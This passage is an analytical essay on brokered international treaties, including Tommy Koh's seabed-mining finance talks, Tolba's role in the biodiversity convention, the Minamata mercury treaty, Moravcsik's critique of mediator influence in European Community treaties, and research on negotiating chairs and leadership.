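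The remaining explanation is commercial. DuPont was ahead of ICI, the main British producer, in developing substitutes, and Reinstein thought this partly explained the two governments' positions. The prices are consistent with this explanation. In 1987 DuPont expected to sell its replacement for CFC-12 at two to four dollars a pound, when CFC-12 cost about 70 cents. An expert panel advising the EPA found that substitutes were held back by the lack of a market for more expensive chemicals, not by any technical barrier, and that only worldwide regulation would create that market. The same panel thought a monopoly unlikely, because companies in many countries could make the substitutes.

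The timing suggests that business interests made a treaty easier to accept but did not start the process. In May 1987 American industry still officially opposed even a 20% cut, although it let officials know it could accept one. According to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont's chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs in March 1988. That month an international panel of scientists announced that the Northern Hemisphere had lost between 1.7% and 3% of its ozone. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont said it would end production as substitutes became available. If profits from substitutes had been its main motive, the company could have announced this six months earlier, when governments signed the protocol.

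## Law of the sea, biodiversity and mercury: brokered treaties with and without the United States

In the ozone talks the United States wanted a treaty, and Tolba helped to find terms for it. Brokers also worked on treaties on the law of the sea, biodiversity and mercury, which the United States resisted for years or never joined, and each negotiation produced an agreed text. Adopting a text at a conference does not bind any state, however. A treaty enters into force only when enough states have ratified it, and it then binds only the states that have joined, which may not be the ones whose conduct matters most.

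### Payments for mining the seabed

More than 150 states took part in the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982. Much of its work concerned fishing, shipping and the width of coastal waters. The hardest dispute was over manganese nodules, lumps on the deep ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN General Assembly had declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind. Under the draft treaty, an International Seabed Authority would license companies and states to mine there, and would also mine through its own company, the Enterprise. The licensed miners would pay the Authority, but the negotiators could not agree how much.

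In 1978 the conference created small negotiating groups, open to any delegation, for its most difficult issues. Tommy Koh, a lawyer who was Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired the group on finance, which had to design a tax for an industry that did not exist. Some delegates thought this impossible and wanted the treaty to contain only principles, leaving the Authority to settle the figures with each applicant later. The group decided to attempt the figures. Koh explained in a memorandum of May 1978, archived with the United Nations' *Co-ordination of marine activities*, that the group's financial experts could not begin until they shared a set of assumptions. They took them from a cost model that J. D. Nyhart and colleagues had built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

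The MIT team estimated that a mining project would cost about $560 million to develop and $100 million a year to run, and would sell about $260 million worth of metal a year. After subtracting the running costs and a tenth of the development costs, Koh arrived at net proceeds of $104 million a year. Delegations still disagreed about how much of this came from mining rather than from shipping and refining, which many governments regarded as theirs to tax. Estimates of the mining share ranged from 20% to 100%, so the profit that the Authority could claim a share of was anywhere from $21 million to $104 million a year.

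Koh then converted the rival offers into dollars.

| Proposal, 1978 | Authority's income from one mine over 20 years |
|---|---|
| India | $1,600 million |
| Norway | $1,050 million |
| Soviet Union | $390 million |
| United States | $355 million |
| Japan | $240 million |
| European Economic Community | $151 million |

The percentages in these offers had been hard to compare because each delegation applied them to a different base. The dollar figures made it clear that India was asking for more than ten times what the Europeans were offering.

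The model also showed what each offer would leave for the miner. Mining companies judged projects by the internal rate of return, the yearly discount rate at which a project's income and spending have the same present value. India's proposal would give a miner 6.68% after American taxes. In a discussion printed with Pal (1979) in *Financial Arrangements*, the geologist Vincent McKelvey pointed out that a treasury bill paid about 10% with no risk. On these figures, nobody would mine under India's terms, and the Authority would collect nothing.

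A Norwegian delegate went to MIT to test compromises on the computer and came back with one he thought both sides might accept. Under it, a miner who paid only a charge on sales would give the Authority $702 million, while one who paid a smaller charge plus a share of profits would give it $981 million. The miner's return would be about 15.3% either way, because the charge on sales was due earlier, when money was worth more to both sides.

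Several delegations questioned the model's assumption that nodules contained 2.8% metal, citing newer studies that put the figure at about 2.4%. If sales fell in proportion, by 14%, net proceeds would fall by more than a third, to about $67 million. The miner would bear most of that loss under a charge on sales but would share it under profit-sharing. So the industrial countries preferred profit-sharing, while developing countries wanted some income that did not depend on a company's accounts.

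### How Koh used the numbers

Mati Pal, the secretary of Koh's group, told an audience in 1979 that there were two schools of thought about the rates. Industrial countries and mining companies looked for a technical answer, such as a normal rate of return. Koh thought there was no such answer and that the rates were a political problem to be settled by bargaining. He saw the model as a way to find out what an offer was worth, and the delegations still had to choose.

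Koh removed some obstacles by changing the terms. The Soviet Union, whose economic system had no concept of profit, wanted a single charge on output. The United States, Japan and the Europeans would not accept this as the only system, so Koh offered it alongside an alternative and let each miner choose. Soviet delegates also opposed the "annual fixed charge to mine" on the ground that states already had a right to mine, so he renamed it an "annual fixed fee".

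By April 1979 Koh had presented a full set of figures to a working group of 21. He described the reaction in the United Nations' *Segundo informe del Presidente del grupo de negociación 2* (1979). Under his mixed system, miners would pay 3% of sales at first and 5% later, plus a share of profits. The industrial countries wanted 1% and 2% instead. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, wanted an additional $60 million payment, half of it just after signature. The Soviet Union disliked several of the terms but said it would accept them as part of a package.

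Koh changed his figures very little, cutting the first charge from 3% to 2%, which cost the Authority only $17 million in total. In return, he revised a separate text on financing the Enterprise. He had planned for it to borrow two-thirds of the capital for its first mine, which the Group of 77 considered too much debt for a new organisation. Koh reduced the borrowed share to half and had member states lend the other half without interest. He explained that developing countries should be more willing to let the miners pay less at the start if they were reassured about the Enterprise. This is integrative bargaining, since each side gave way on the issue that mattered less to it.

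The shift in delegates' positions is better evidence of Koh's influence than their praise for him, which is weak evidence because diplomats routinely thank their chairmen. In 1979 a Group of 77 task force recommended a 15% return after national taxes as a guide for setting the payments. A year after India had made its offer within the bloc, the bloc was using the miners' own measure, at a level close to the one Norway had calculated. Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argued that a model that seems independent and credible can let negotiators leave entrenched positions without conceding to an opponent. The MIT team provided intellectual leadership in this sense, and Koh turned its results into terms.

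The industrial countries were more guarded. Thailand's delegate asked them whether they accepted the returns Koh's figures implied and, if not, what returns they wanted. They replied that the calculations were correct but rested on assumptions that might never come true, so they could not answer. The final text moved further toward their position, with charges of 2% and later 4%, and a profit share that rose with the miner's rate of return.

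### The American refusal and the agreement of 1994

Koh became president of the whole conference in 1981, just as Ronald Reagan's new administration ordered a review of the American position. The administration objected mainly to limits on how much metal miners could produce, rules that would make companies transfer technology to the Enterprise, and voting arrangements that gave industrial countries too little control. The payments were not among its main complaints.

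In April 1982 the conference tried to meet some of these concerns by promising companies that had already invested in exploration an exclusive right to their sites and, once the treaty was in force, an automatic contract to mine. Koh (1983), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, argued that the production limits would have no practical effect under any reasonable forecast, so the American objection to them was ideological. He may have been right about the forecasts, but if the limits had no effect, the developing-country majority would have lost little by dropping them, so his argument applies equally to its insistence on keeping them. Sebenius had warned that the rationality of models may be irrelevant when negotiators' basic values clash.

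On 30 April 1982 the United States asked for a vote, the conference's first on a matter of substance. The convention passed by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, including the Soviet Union, Britain and West Germany. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela joined the United States in voting against it. In July Reagan announced that the United States would not sign but regarded the parts unrelated to seabed mining as developing customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

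The convention took more than eleven years to get the 60 ratifications it needed, nearly all of them from developing countries. As the total approached 60, the industrial countries had reason to worry about a mining regime that they had not shaped and did not belong to. The developing countries were also worried for good reason, since they might have to run an Authority and an Enterprise without the states that had most of the money and technology.

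In 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal consultations on the mining rules (International Seabed Authority, *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining*, 2002). A few delegates from both camps later circulated an anonymous draft with a picture of a boat on its cover. Because the "boat paper" named no author, governments could discuss it without appearing to accept a rival's proposal. The General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement in July 1994, and the convention entered into force that November, twelve and a half years after its adoption.

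The 1994 agreement removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer. It divided the Authority's council into chambers, each of which could block a decision, and reserved a seat for the largest economy if that country joined. It also cancelled the obligation to fund the Enterprise's first mine. General principles replaced nearly all of the payment schedule that Koh had negotiated, much as the sceptics in his group had wanted in 1978.

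American power clearly affected these terms, since the new text answered most of the objections of 1982. Developing countries also found it easier to agree because metal prices had stayed too low for mining to be profitable, so they were giving up income that nobody expected soon. The collapse of the Soviet bloc helped too, by weakening support for state-run enterprises. It also mattered that Britain and West Germany had refused to join in 1982. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) compared the preferences of 149 states over voting rules and could explain why the main industrial countries rejected the 1982 version.

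The rewritten rules brought in Germany, Japan, Britain and eventually nearly every other industrial country, but not the United States. President Bill Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but the Senate has never voted on either. Opponents such as Groves (2012), in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention*, argued that American companies could mine under domestic law and would be worse off under the Authority. The brokers of 1994 had removed the government's main objections, but two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a treaty to approve it.

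Most of the convention works without American membership. It limits territorial waters to 12 nautical miles and the zones in which coastal states control fishing and minerals to 200. It also protects passage through straits and requires states to submit many disputes to a court or tribunal. The United States claimed its own 200-mile zone in 1983 and follows most of these rules as customary law. States have continued to build on the convention, adopting an agreement on biodiversity in the high seas in June 2023 that entered into force in January 2026.

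The mining regime has accomplished much less. By 2023 the Authority had granted 31 exploration contracts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), but commercial mining had not begun. Its members are still arguing about payments, again with competing models. *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (DSM Observer, 2019) reports that an African group's model left miners a high return even with a royalty of 20%, while China's supported no more than 2%. *Mining Code Countdown* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Authority's council was still negotiating the rules for commercial mining in March 2026. Meanwhile, an American firm, The Metals Company, has tried to mine the international seabed without the Authority's permission. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that other governments regard this as a danger to the whole system. The absence of the United States matters a great deal here because a company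 with American backing can try to leave the regime altogether.

### Biodiversity: the same broker without American pressure

In 1987 the United States proposed a convention to bring order to the many existing conservation treaties. UNEP, still under Tolba, convened experts the following year, and the project grew. Developing countries, which have most of the world's species, would not agree to protect them for everyone's benefit without something in return. They wanted control over their genetic resources, a share of the profits when foreign companies turned plants or microbes into products, access to technology, and new funding. American officials feared for their biotechnology industry's patents and did not want to commit to payments set by other countries.

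The last negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 11 May 1992. Governments planned to sign the convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, less than a month later. The Chilean diplomat Vicente Sánchez chaired the negotiating committee, but as the deadline approached Tolba intervened directly, as he had in Geneva in 1987. He consulted heads of delegation in small groups and pressed them to accept compromise wording on the articles still in dispute. Delegates adopted the text on 22 May.

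The compromise on finance let developing countries and donors adopt the text while leaving part of their dispute for later. Developing countries wanted a new fund controlled by all the parties. Donors wanted to use the Global Environment Facility, a fund linked to the World Bank in which they had more influence. The delegates agreed on a mechanism that would answer to the parties and named the Facility to run it for the time being. Several donors then declared that the parties could not decide how much each donor must pay.

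IISD's obituary calls Tolba the architect of the biodiversity convention as well as of the Montreal Protocol. His personal effect is harder to isolate in Nairobi, because the Rio deadline pushed every delegation to agree on a text. Without him they might have missed the deadline, and a later agreement would have lacked the publicity of a summit. But the principles the obituary lists for him include concrete, measurable actions with dates and financial support. The convention provided for financial support but set no dates or amounts for conservation, and many of its duties apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

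Much of the difference from ozone lay outside Tolba's control. In 1987 he could build on an American proposal for deep cuts, and the threat of lost trade gave other countries a reason to join. In 1992 no major power was pressing for strict obligations. Scientists also had no common measure, like ozone-depleting potential, for comparing a hectare of rainforest with a coral reef. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, while farmers, loggers, fishing fleets and builders everywhere destroy habitats.

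The American election also played a part. In *Confessions of a lucky negotiator*, Koh (2014), who chaired the preparations for the Earth Summit, recalled that the European Union led the developed countries because the United States could not do so while President George H. W. Bush was seeking re-election. William Reilly, who headed the American delegation in Rio, asked the White House to consider changes that would allow the United States to sign the biodiversity convention. The White House refused, and someone leaked his request to the press. In the similar dispute over ozone, Reagan had sided with the officials who wanted a treaty.

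Koh's work before the summit shows how much a broker depends on timing. The chairman of one of his committees offered a compromise text for the Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of principles, before delegations were ready to settle. Developing countries accused the chairman of bias and refused to continue under him. Koh waited until India and Norway asked him to take over. He made them prepare a draft first, limited the talks to eight developed and eight developing countries, and had an agreed text two days later.

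The biodiversity convention needed only 30 ratifications and entered into force in December 1993, nineteen months after its adoption. That June, Clinton had signed the same text that Bush had rejected, so whether an agreement was acceptable to the United States evidently depended on who was president as well as on the broker. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention by 16 votes to 3 in 1994, but its supporters could not count on two-thirds of the full Senate, and the leadership never called a vote.

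Nearly every country except the United States has joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. The parties have added protocols on genetically modified organisms and on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, and in 2022 they set a target of protecting 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030. The United States attends as an observer and has paid into the Global Environment Facility. Its absence weakens the rules on biotechnology and benefit-sharing, since many of the companies in these fields are American. It explains less of the habitat loss, which depends heavily on what members such as Brazil and Indonesia do. The parties fully met none of the twenty global targets they set for 2020.

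### Mercury: information first, then an American reversal

Mercury from power stations, small gold mines and factories can travel across continents. In water, microbes turn some of it into methylmercury, which builds up in fish and damages the nervous systems of people who eat them, and especially of their unborn children. The Minamata Convention on Mercury is named after a Japanese city where a chemical factory's waste poisoned thousands of people from the 1950s on.

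UNEP's secretariat published a global assessment in 2002 that presented mercury as an international problem. It then kept supplying governments with information about the scale of the damage and the options for dealing with it. This intellectual leadership by an international organisation kept mercury on the agenda. UNEP and the European Union were also among the most active in seeking a deal that others could accept.

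For years they did not get a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary partnerships, and China and India also opposed binding rules. The assessment had been available for six years when UNEP's governing council met in February 2009, a month after Barack Obama took office. The American delegation announced that it now supported a binding treaty. China and India dropped their opposition, and the council agreed to start negotiations.

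As long as the United States objected, other opponents could leave it to take the blame. When it changed its position, they could no longer do so, and holding out became politically harder without American officials having to threaten anyone. The United States had also passed a law in 2008 to ban exports of elemental mercury from 2013, which made its new position more credible. The European Union adopted a similar ban, also in 2008.

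Judging by the timing, governments most likely agreed in 2009 and not earlier because the United States reversed its position. They had a proposal ready to accept because UNEP and the governments that favoured a treaty had spent years on the evidence and the options. Without that work, the new administration would have had much less to support, so the agreement depended on both American power and ideas developed years earlier.

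The 2009 decision settled only that the treaty would be binding. Late in 2012, governments still disagreed about control measures and the form of the financial mechanism. They finished the text in January 2013, after five negotiating sessions, and adopted it in Japan that October. Each party must ban new mercury mines and close existing ones within 15 years of joining. The convention also set 2020 as the general deadline for ending the manufacture and trade of many products containing mercury, such as certain batteries and lamps.

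The Minamata Convention's rules are looser where compliance would cost more. New coal-fired power stations must use the best available techniques to limit emissions, but governments have more time and more choice with existing ones. Small-scale gold mining is the largest source of mercury emissions. Countries where it is widespread must write national plans to reduce mercury use in mining and eliminate it where feasible, but the treaty sets no deadline for ending it.

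In November 2013 the United States became the first country to join. Obama's officials concluded that existing American law allowed them to carry out the obligations, so they accepted the convention as an executive agreement without seeking the Senate's consent. China and India, the two main emerging economies that had once opposed binding rules, ratified in 2016 and 2018 respectively.

### Who has to join before a treaty starts

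| Treaty | Text adopted | Ratifications needed | Entry into force | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | April 1982 | 60 | November 1994 | Never joined |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | May 1992 | 30 | December 1993 | Signed in 1993, never ratified |
| Minamata Convention | October 2013 | 50 | August 2017 | Joined in November 2013 |

All three conventions entered into force once enough states had joined, with no extra weight for large ones. The Montreal Protocol had also set a threshold for CFC consumption, so it could not take effect until it covered most of that consumption. Counting states alone makes entry into force easier and stops one powerful government from preventing it. But it also allows a treaty to take effect with very little of the relevant activity under its rules, as the law of the sea convention would have done in 1994 if its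 supporters had not rewritten the mining rules first.

A weighted rule might have left the law of the sea and biodiversity conventions waiting for a Senate vote that never came, rather than bringing the United States in. Koh and Tolba could bargain with American delegates, but they had little to offer the senators who would decide on ratification. Obama could bring the United States into the mercury convention without Senate approval because it required little change to American law.

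## European Community treaties: the argument that states need no broker

Scholars who think that agreements depend on brokers often cite Koh and Tolba as examples. Andrew Moravcsik, in *A New Statecraft* (1999), objected that these scholars picked negotiations they already knew had succeeded, described what an active mediator had done, and inferred that the mediator had caused the success. He said they seldom asked whether governments would have reached the same agreement anyway. To find out, he examined five major agreements among the members of the European Community (EC), the predecessor of the European Union. His argument about the officials of international organisations has four steps.

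1. Officials who have no votes, money or means of coercion can influence a negotiation only through information and ideas.
2. They change the outcome only if governments lack this information or these ideas and need them to reach a good deal.
3. Governments rarely lack them, because they have far larger staffs than any international organisation, long experience of negotiating and more at stake.
4. Governments therefore usually find efficient deals by themselves, and an outside broker adds little.

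If governments can find efficient deals (those on the Pareto frontier) without help, the terms should depend on what each government wants and how much it would lose if the talks failed.

Moravcsik did not deny that somebody has to suggest compromises, but he thought governments do this themselves, either because they badly want an agreement or because they have little stake in a dispute and can mediate between those who do. Koh was the ambassador of a small state, so he is less of a problem for this argument than Tolba, who was a UN official.

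### What officials might have that governments lack

The argument depends mostly on its third step, in which Moravcsik considered five things that might be scarce among governments but plentiful among officials. For each, he worked out where officials should matter most if it explained their influence.

| What governments might lack | Moravcsik's doubt | Where officials should matter most |
|---|---|---|
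| Creativity and political skill | De Gaulle, Adenauer and Thatcher had plenty of both | Wherever the most gifted officials are in office |
| A mediator they trust | Officials often want more extreme outcomes than governments do | Disputes over who gains, such as farm prices |
| The standing to speak for Europe | National leaders also appeal to European ideals | Later treaties, if European feeling grows over time |
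| Technical knowledge | The EC had few technical specialists of its own | Complex subjects such as farming and money |
| Coordination among their own ministries and interest groups | None in principle, but the problem should be rare | New issues that cut across many ministries |

Only the last explanation places the difficulty inside states. The other four treat each government as a single actor that knows its own interests but cannot work out a deal with other governments.

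### The Treaty of Rome, farm policy and money

In everyday EC law-making, the European Commission, the Community's executive, had the sole right to propose laws, so governments had to listen to it whether or not it was persuasive. Treaty changes needed every government's consent, and the Commission had no formal power over them. Moravcsik therefore studied treaty bargains, hoping to observe persuasion alone. He checked who first made the proposals that succeeded, who arranged the compromises and who won over groups at home. He also checked whether officials got the terms they had asked for, and whether the same people succeeded repeatedly, as they should have if they owed their success to skill.

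German and Dutch politicians made the main proposals for the Treaty of Rome of 1957, in which six countries agreed to create a common market. Jean Monnet, the French official who first headed the European Coal and Steel Community, has long received credit for the treaty, but he opposed the common market until late in the talks. He preferred a joint organisation for atomic energy, Euratom, and privately urged the German and French leaders to drop the market. Germany would not accept Euratom without the market. Konrad Adenauer and Guy Mollet, who led the German and French governments, settled the main compromises directly, sometimes with help from the Belgian and Dutch foreign ministers. Monnet organised socialist parties and trade unions in support of integration, but ratification depended more on business, farmers and conservatives.

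In the 1960s the same six countries negotiated a common agricultural policy. Sicco Mansholt, the commissioner for agriculture, wanted low support prices and a market open to imports. The governments chose high prices and protection from imports, which suited French and German farmers. The Commission drafted many of the texts, and Moravcsik argued that earlier scholars had mistaken this drafting for influence. In nearly every controversial case, he argued, the Commission had first abandoned its own position. In 1965 its president, Walter Hallstein, tried to tie the farm agreement to central EC financing. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, boycotted EC meetings for six months, and Hallstein eventually had to resign.

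The European Monetary System of 1979 limited movements in exchange rates. Roy Jenkins, then president of the Commission, had made speeches in favour of monetary integration, but Helmut Schmidt of Germany and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France started the talks and ran them through personal representatives. Jenkins later estimated that he had contributed less than a quarter of their proposals. His one distinctive idea, a large transfer of money to poorer members, was not seriously considered.

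Jacques Delors is the strongest candidate for influence over the Maastricht Treaty, which governments agreed in 1991. As president of the Commission, he had chaired a committee of central bank governors that produced the blueprint for a single currency, and an associate claimed that Delors had written every phrase of it. Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee, including Delors, and none could recall Delors introducing or blocking a significant proposal. Most of the blueprint came from a report written twenty years earlier. Helmut Kohl and François Mitterrand, the German and French leaders, had already set the committee's mandate so that it would reach a fairly favourable conclusion.

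In the treaty talks that followed, Delors sided with France and Italy against several German demands, including an independent central bank, and the Germans won nearly all of them. He also helped organise a radical Dutch draft that almost all the other governments refused even to discuss. But he had some effect on secondary matters, such as money for the poorer countries and the legal form of the rules on social policy.

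### The exception: the single market

Moravcsik accepted that officials had made a difference to the Single European Act, agreed in 1985. By then most tariffs within the EC had gone, but companies still faced different product standards, customs paperwork and national rules on services. The Commission combined nearly 300 measures into one plan for a single market, and governments agreed to pass much of it by majority vote. In the other four negotiations, governments had put forward detailed proposals before the officials did or at about the same time, but they had not done so for the Single European Act.

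The reason was domestic. Ministries that regulated protected industries had often opposed opening them, and the multinational companies that stood to gain were poorly organised. No single ministry was responsible for customs forms, food-processing rules, telecommunications and industrial standards together, so nobody in a national government had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them. The Commission was small and covered all these subjects. It had contacts with companies across Europe and had encouraged them to form a lobby.

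Delors had less to do with this than his reputation suggests. His predecessors had pursued similar measures since 1969, and one commissioner, Karl-Heinz Narjes, had won agreement on a common customs form before Delors arrived. Delors toured the capitals before taking office and found no support for the reforms he preferred, which concerned money, defence and the EC's institutions. Officials helped governments notice a bargain they wanted, but did not change how the governments divided the gains. Moravcsik expected such opportunities for officials to be brief, since governments and interest groups soon learn to handle a new issue themselves. Tolba's draft of April 1987 also partly fits this exception, because it strengthened one side in a dispute among American agencies.

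### How far the European cases reach

The evidence against the influence of Monnet, Mansholt and Jenkins is strong because they publicly sought things that governments then rejected. The evidence that the bargaining was efficient is weaker, because Moravcsik's criteria would not reveal a good deal that nobody had thought of. He counted a negotiation as efficient if no participant complained of a poor outcome, no later commentator identified large missed gains, governments had many alternatives before them, and they had neglected no major interest.

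All five negotiations also ended in agreement. Moravcsik replied that each included both failed and successful proposals, which he could compare. That comparison helps identify whose ideas governments adopted, but not how often talks collapse because they lack a broker. An official's later failures also don't prove that earlier success was luck, since even a very skilled broker will fail when no deal would suit everyone.

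The EC was also an unusually easy place to negotiate, because its members were about a dozen democracies with capable civil services that had been bargaining with one another for forty years. Moravcsik pointed out that this could support either of two conclusions. If the well-staffed Commission rarely has informal influence, weaker secretariats elsewhere should have even less. But if governments need help mainly when they are numerous, dissimilar and unfamiliar with one another, they would need it least in the EC. The second conclusion seems safer for a conference of 150 states, many of which send delegations of two or three people.

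### Young's reply

Young replied later in 1999 that this argument left out the main thing brokers do. He argued that because brokers are not protagonists in the dispute, they can free the parties from their own threats, promises and commitments, even if they know no more than anyone else. For example, a minister who has promised parliament never to accept a quota may know that a quota with a five-year delay would suit both sides, and the other side may know it too. But neither wants to propose it, because whoever does will be seen to have given way.

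In both the ozone and law of the sea talks, negotiators had the information they needed about the deal but lacked someone who could propose it without conceding anything. Robert Reinstein and his friend from the European Commission needed a Swedish delegate to propose their compromise on ozone, and the "boat paper" on seabed mining named no author for much the same reason. Yet the help came from a national delegate in the first case and a few delegates from both camps in the second, so Moravcsik could fairly answer that governments had again managed without an international official.

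In *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, Moravcsik (1999) answered that he had already tested this explanation, which he called the honest broker. If it were right, governments would misjudge one another's real preferences, fail to suggest the key compromises themselves and regard officials as more impartial than other governments. Officials would also matter most where the conflict over gains is sharpest. He found none of these patterns in the EC. The first is irrelevant to Young's point, since parties can understand each other completely and still be stuck. The absence of the other three counts against Young, at least in Europe.

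Young and Moravcsik also disagreed about why negotiations drag on. Young pointed to the long rounds of trade and arms talks, and to failures over climate and the law of the sea, as signs that states find bargaining hard. Moravcsik thought that most delays came from domestic politics. His example was nuclear arms talks, which moved slowly until Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims and then finished quickly. The American reversal on mercury in 2009 had a similar effect. Both examples show that a change in what governments want can be enough to end a deadlock, but they provide little evidence about deadlocks in which governments already want compatible things, the kind Young had in mind.

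Records of what governments would privately have accepted could show whether Young's or Moravcsik's account fits better. If Young is right, historians should find that delegations had permission to accept terms they refused to propose, and that the same terms won more support when a neutral person presented them than when a rival did. If Moravcsik is right, governments should have changed what they would accept before the compromise was drafted, after an election or a change in the economy, and it should hardly have mattered who drafted it. It would also help to know how many other people were able and willing to broker the compromise, because if there were several, the talks needed a broker but could have succeeded with a different one.

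### What a chair can do

Conferences usually choose a chair in advance to do at least some of this work. Jonas Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argued that states give chairs authority because talks without one tend to run into predictable problems. Competing proposals crowd the agenda, and delegations hide what they would accept, so negotiators fail to see possible deals. A group of states may also need someone to negotiate with outsiders on its behalf.

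A chair gains influence partly through private information. Delegations meet the chair separately and reveal how far they can go, which they would not tell a rival. The chair can then look for a deal within everyone's limits without disclosing them. Secretariats add technical and legal knowledge that a small delegation could get only at some expense.

The chair also controls procedure. A chair can decide the order of issues, call or delay meetings, move a dispute to a smaller group, give delegates the floor and sum up what they have agreed. The most valuable procedural power is probably the right to write a single negotiating text, because delegates then have to argue about the chair's wording instead of their own rival drafts.

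Moravcsik doubted that parties who hide their limits from each other would reveal them to an honest broker, unless the broker had some power of their own. His objection is weaker for chairs, who have some power because a delegation that tells the chair nothing risks a draft that ignores its concerns. But delegations still have reason to exaggerate, so the chair's information may be better than anyone else's without being accurate.

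Tallberg also expected chairs to use these advantages for themselves. When several deals would satisfy everybody, a chair can steer the talks toward the one it likes best. It has more room to do this under majority voting than under unanimity, which leaves fewer acceptable deals. If the post rotates, governments may tolerate some self-interest because each will get its turn. They have more reason to pick a country with moderate or weak preferences, and to watch it closely, when they elect a chair for a long conference. Tallberg said it would count against the theory if chairs' influence followed no pattern or came from something other than information and procedure.

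Tallberg tested his theory mainly on the European Union, where governments took turns holding the presidency of the Council, the body in which they meet. He studied Germany's handling of talks on the EU's budget plans and France's handling of the treaty talks of 2000, and concluded that the presidency helped to reconcile opposing positions and let the government holding it shape who gained. In his 2006 book *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, he found firm support for the theory in EU negotiations, but asked whether the EU is too unusual for the findings to apply elsewhere.

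These findings can be reconciled with Moravcsik's. By his account, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands mediated the Maastricht negotiations as each held the presidency in turn, helped by fewer than a dozen Council officials. In 1985 the Italian presidency forced a decision on the single market. EC governments therefore did use brokers, but they preferred to give the role to one another.

A chair who exploits the position too openly may lose the influence that comes with it. In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators*, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) studied the global climate talks and argued that negotiators let a chair go beyond procedure and suggest compromises only when they trust the chair to be competent and to act in good faith and in everyone's interest. A chair's access to private information therefore depends partly on trust, and a chair known for serving one country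 will learn less.

### Telling leadership from ordinary bargaining

This research is of little use unless observers can recognise leadership. Skodvin and Andresen (2006), in *Leadership Revisited*, found that the usual definitions are too ambiguous to separate leadership from other bargaining behaviour, and that the same ambiguity arises when researchers try to identify leaders in real negotiations. For example, a government that proposes a compromise fairly close to its own preference may be guiding the others toward a joint solution or simply haggling, and the proposal would look the same in both cases.

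Researchers are then tempted to judge by the result, saying that a government led if the talks succeeded and haggled if they failed. This makes the claim that leadership produces agreements circular, because by this test no failed negotiation could have had a leader. Moravcsik saw this problem in the literature on Monnet and Delors, whose admirers inferred vision and skill from the two men's success and then used those qualities to explain it.

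Young and Osherenko (1993), in *Polar Politics*, took more care than most by including a failure among their five cases. Four cases led to regimes, which covered North Pacific fur seals, the Svalbard islands, polar bears and the ozone layer. In the fifth, the Arctic states had created no regime for Arctic haze, a form of air pollution. The contributors tested a shared list of hypotheses about power, interests, knowledge and outside events. They found that prominent individuals were regularly involved at critical moments. A dominant state did not reliably produce a regime, and several factors together explained the outcomes better than any single factor.

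Four successes and one failure are too few to show that leadership caused the difference. Showing this would also require knowing whether equally able people had worked on Arctic haze and failed. Two years later Levy and colleagues, drawing partly on these cases, concluded that regimes can form by several routes and that searching for necessary conditions was likely to be fruitless.

In *International regime formation and leadership*, a thesis on the Antarctic Treaty, Hall makes the stronger claim that political leadership is necessary for agreement, though not sufficient. Even if that is true, leadership may explain little about why some negotiations succeed and others fail. Moravcsik compared an ever-present supply of willing brokers to the oxygen in a fire, which is necessary but does not explain why one house burned down and its neighbour did not.

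A claim of leadership is more convincing if it meets three conditions. The supposed leader must have done something identifiable, such as circulating a draft or making an offer on a known date. Other parties must then have changed their positions, which a historian can check by comparing their instructions, statements or votes before and after. Nothing else, such as an election, a fall in prices or the same proposal from somebody else, must explain the change equally well. The claim for Delors on the single currency fails the second condition, because he drafted a great deal but changed nobody's position on the main terms. The claim for Monnet on the common market fails the third, because others had already proposed it. The claim for the Commission on the single market comes close to meeting all three, although governments were already moving in that direction.

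The conditions are harder to apply to intellectual leaders. An idea may take twenty years to change a government's position, and by then it usually has many sponsors. Researchers can still look for a report or finding that officials cited when they changed their instructions.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 shows how the test works. During the preparatory talks in Washington, the Soviet Union resisted the draft of Article IV, which set aside the dispute over who owned Antarctica without requiring any country to give up its claim. Hall reports in *Casey and the Antarctic Treaty negotiations* that Richard Casey, Australia's foreign minister, raised this with Nikolai Firubin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, in Queensland in March 1959. The Soviet government changed its position, which Firubin confirmed in a letter. Its delegates in Washington, who had seemed immovable, became active and flexible.

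The meeting is an identifiable act, and the letter is good evidence that the Soviet position changed. The third condition is less certain, because Moscow may already have decided it wanted a treaty, in which case Casey gave it a convenient occasion to say so. Soviet instructions from the weeks before the meeting would help settle the question.

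## The Baruch Plan of 1946: power and expert ideas without an agreement

In 1946, American and Soviet delegates tried to agree on how to control atomic energy, and failed. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and its delegation brought a detailed plan that leading scientists had helped to write. The failure of the talks suggests that power and good ideas are not enough to create a regime.

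The negotiations took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed to propose the Commission in December 1945, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

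### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

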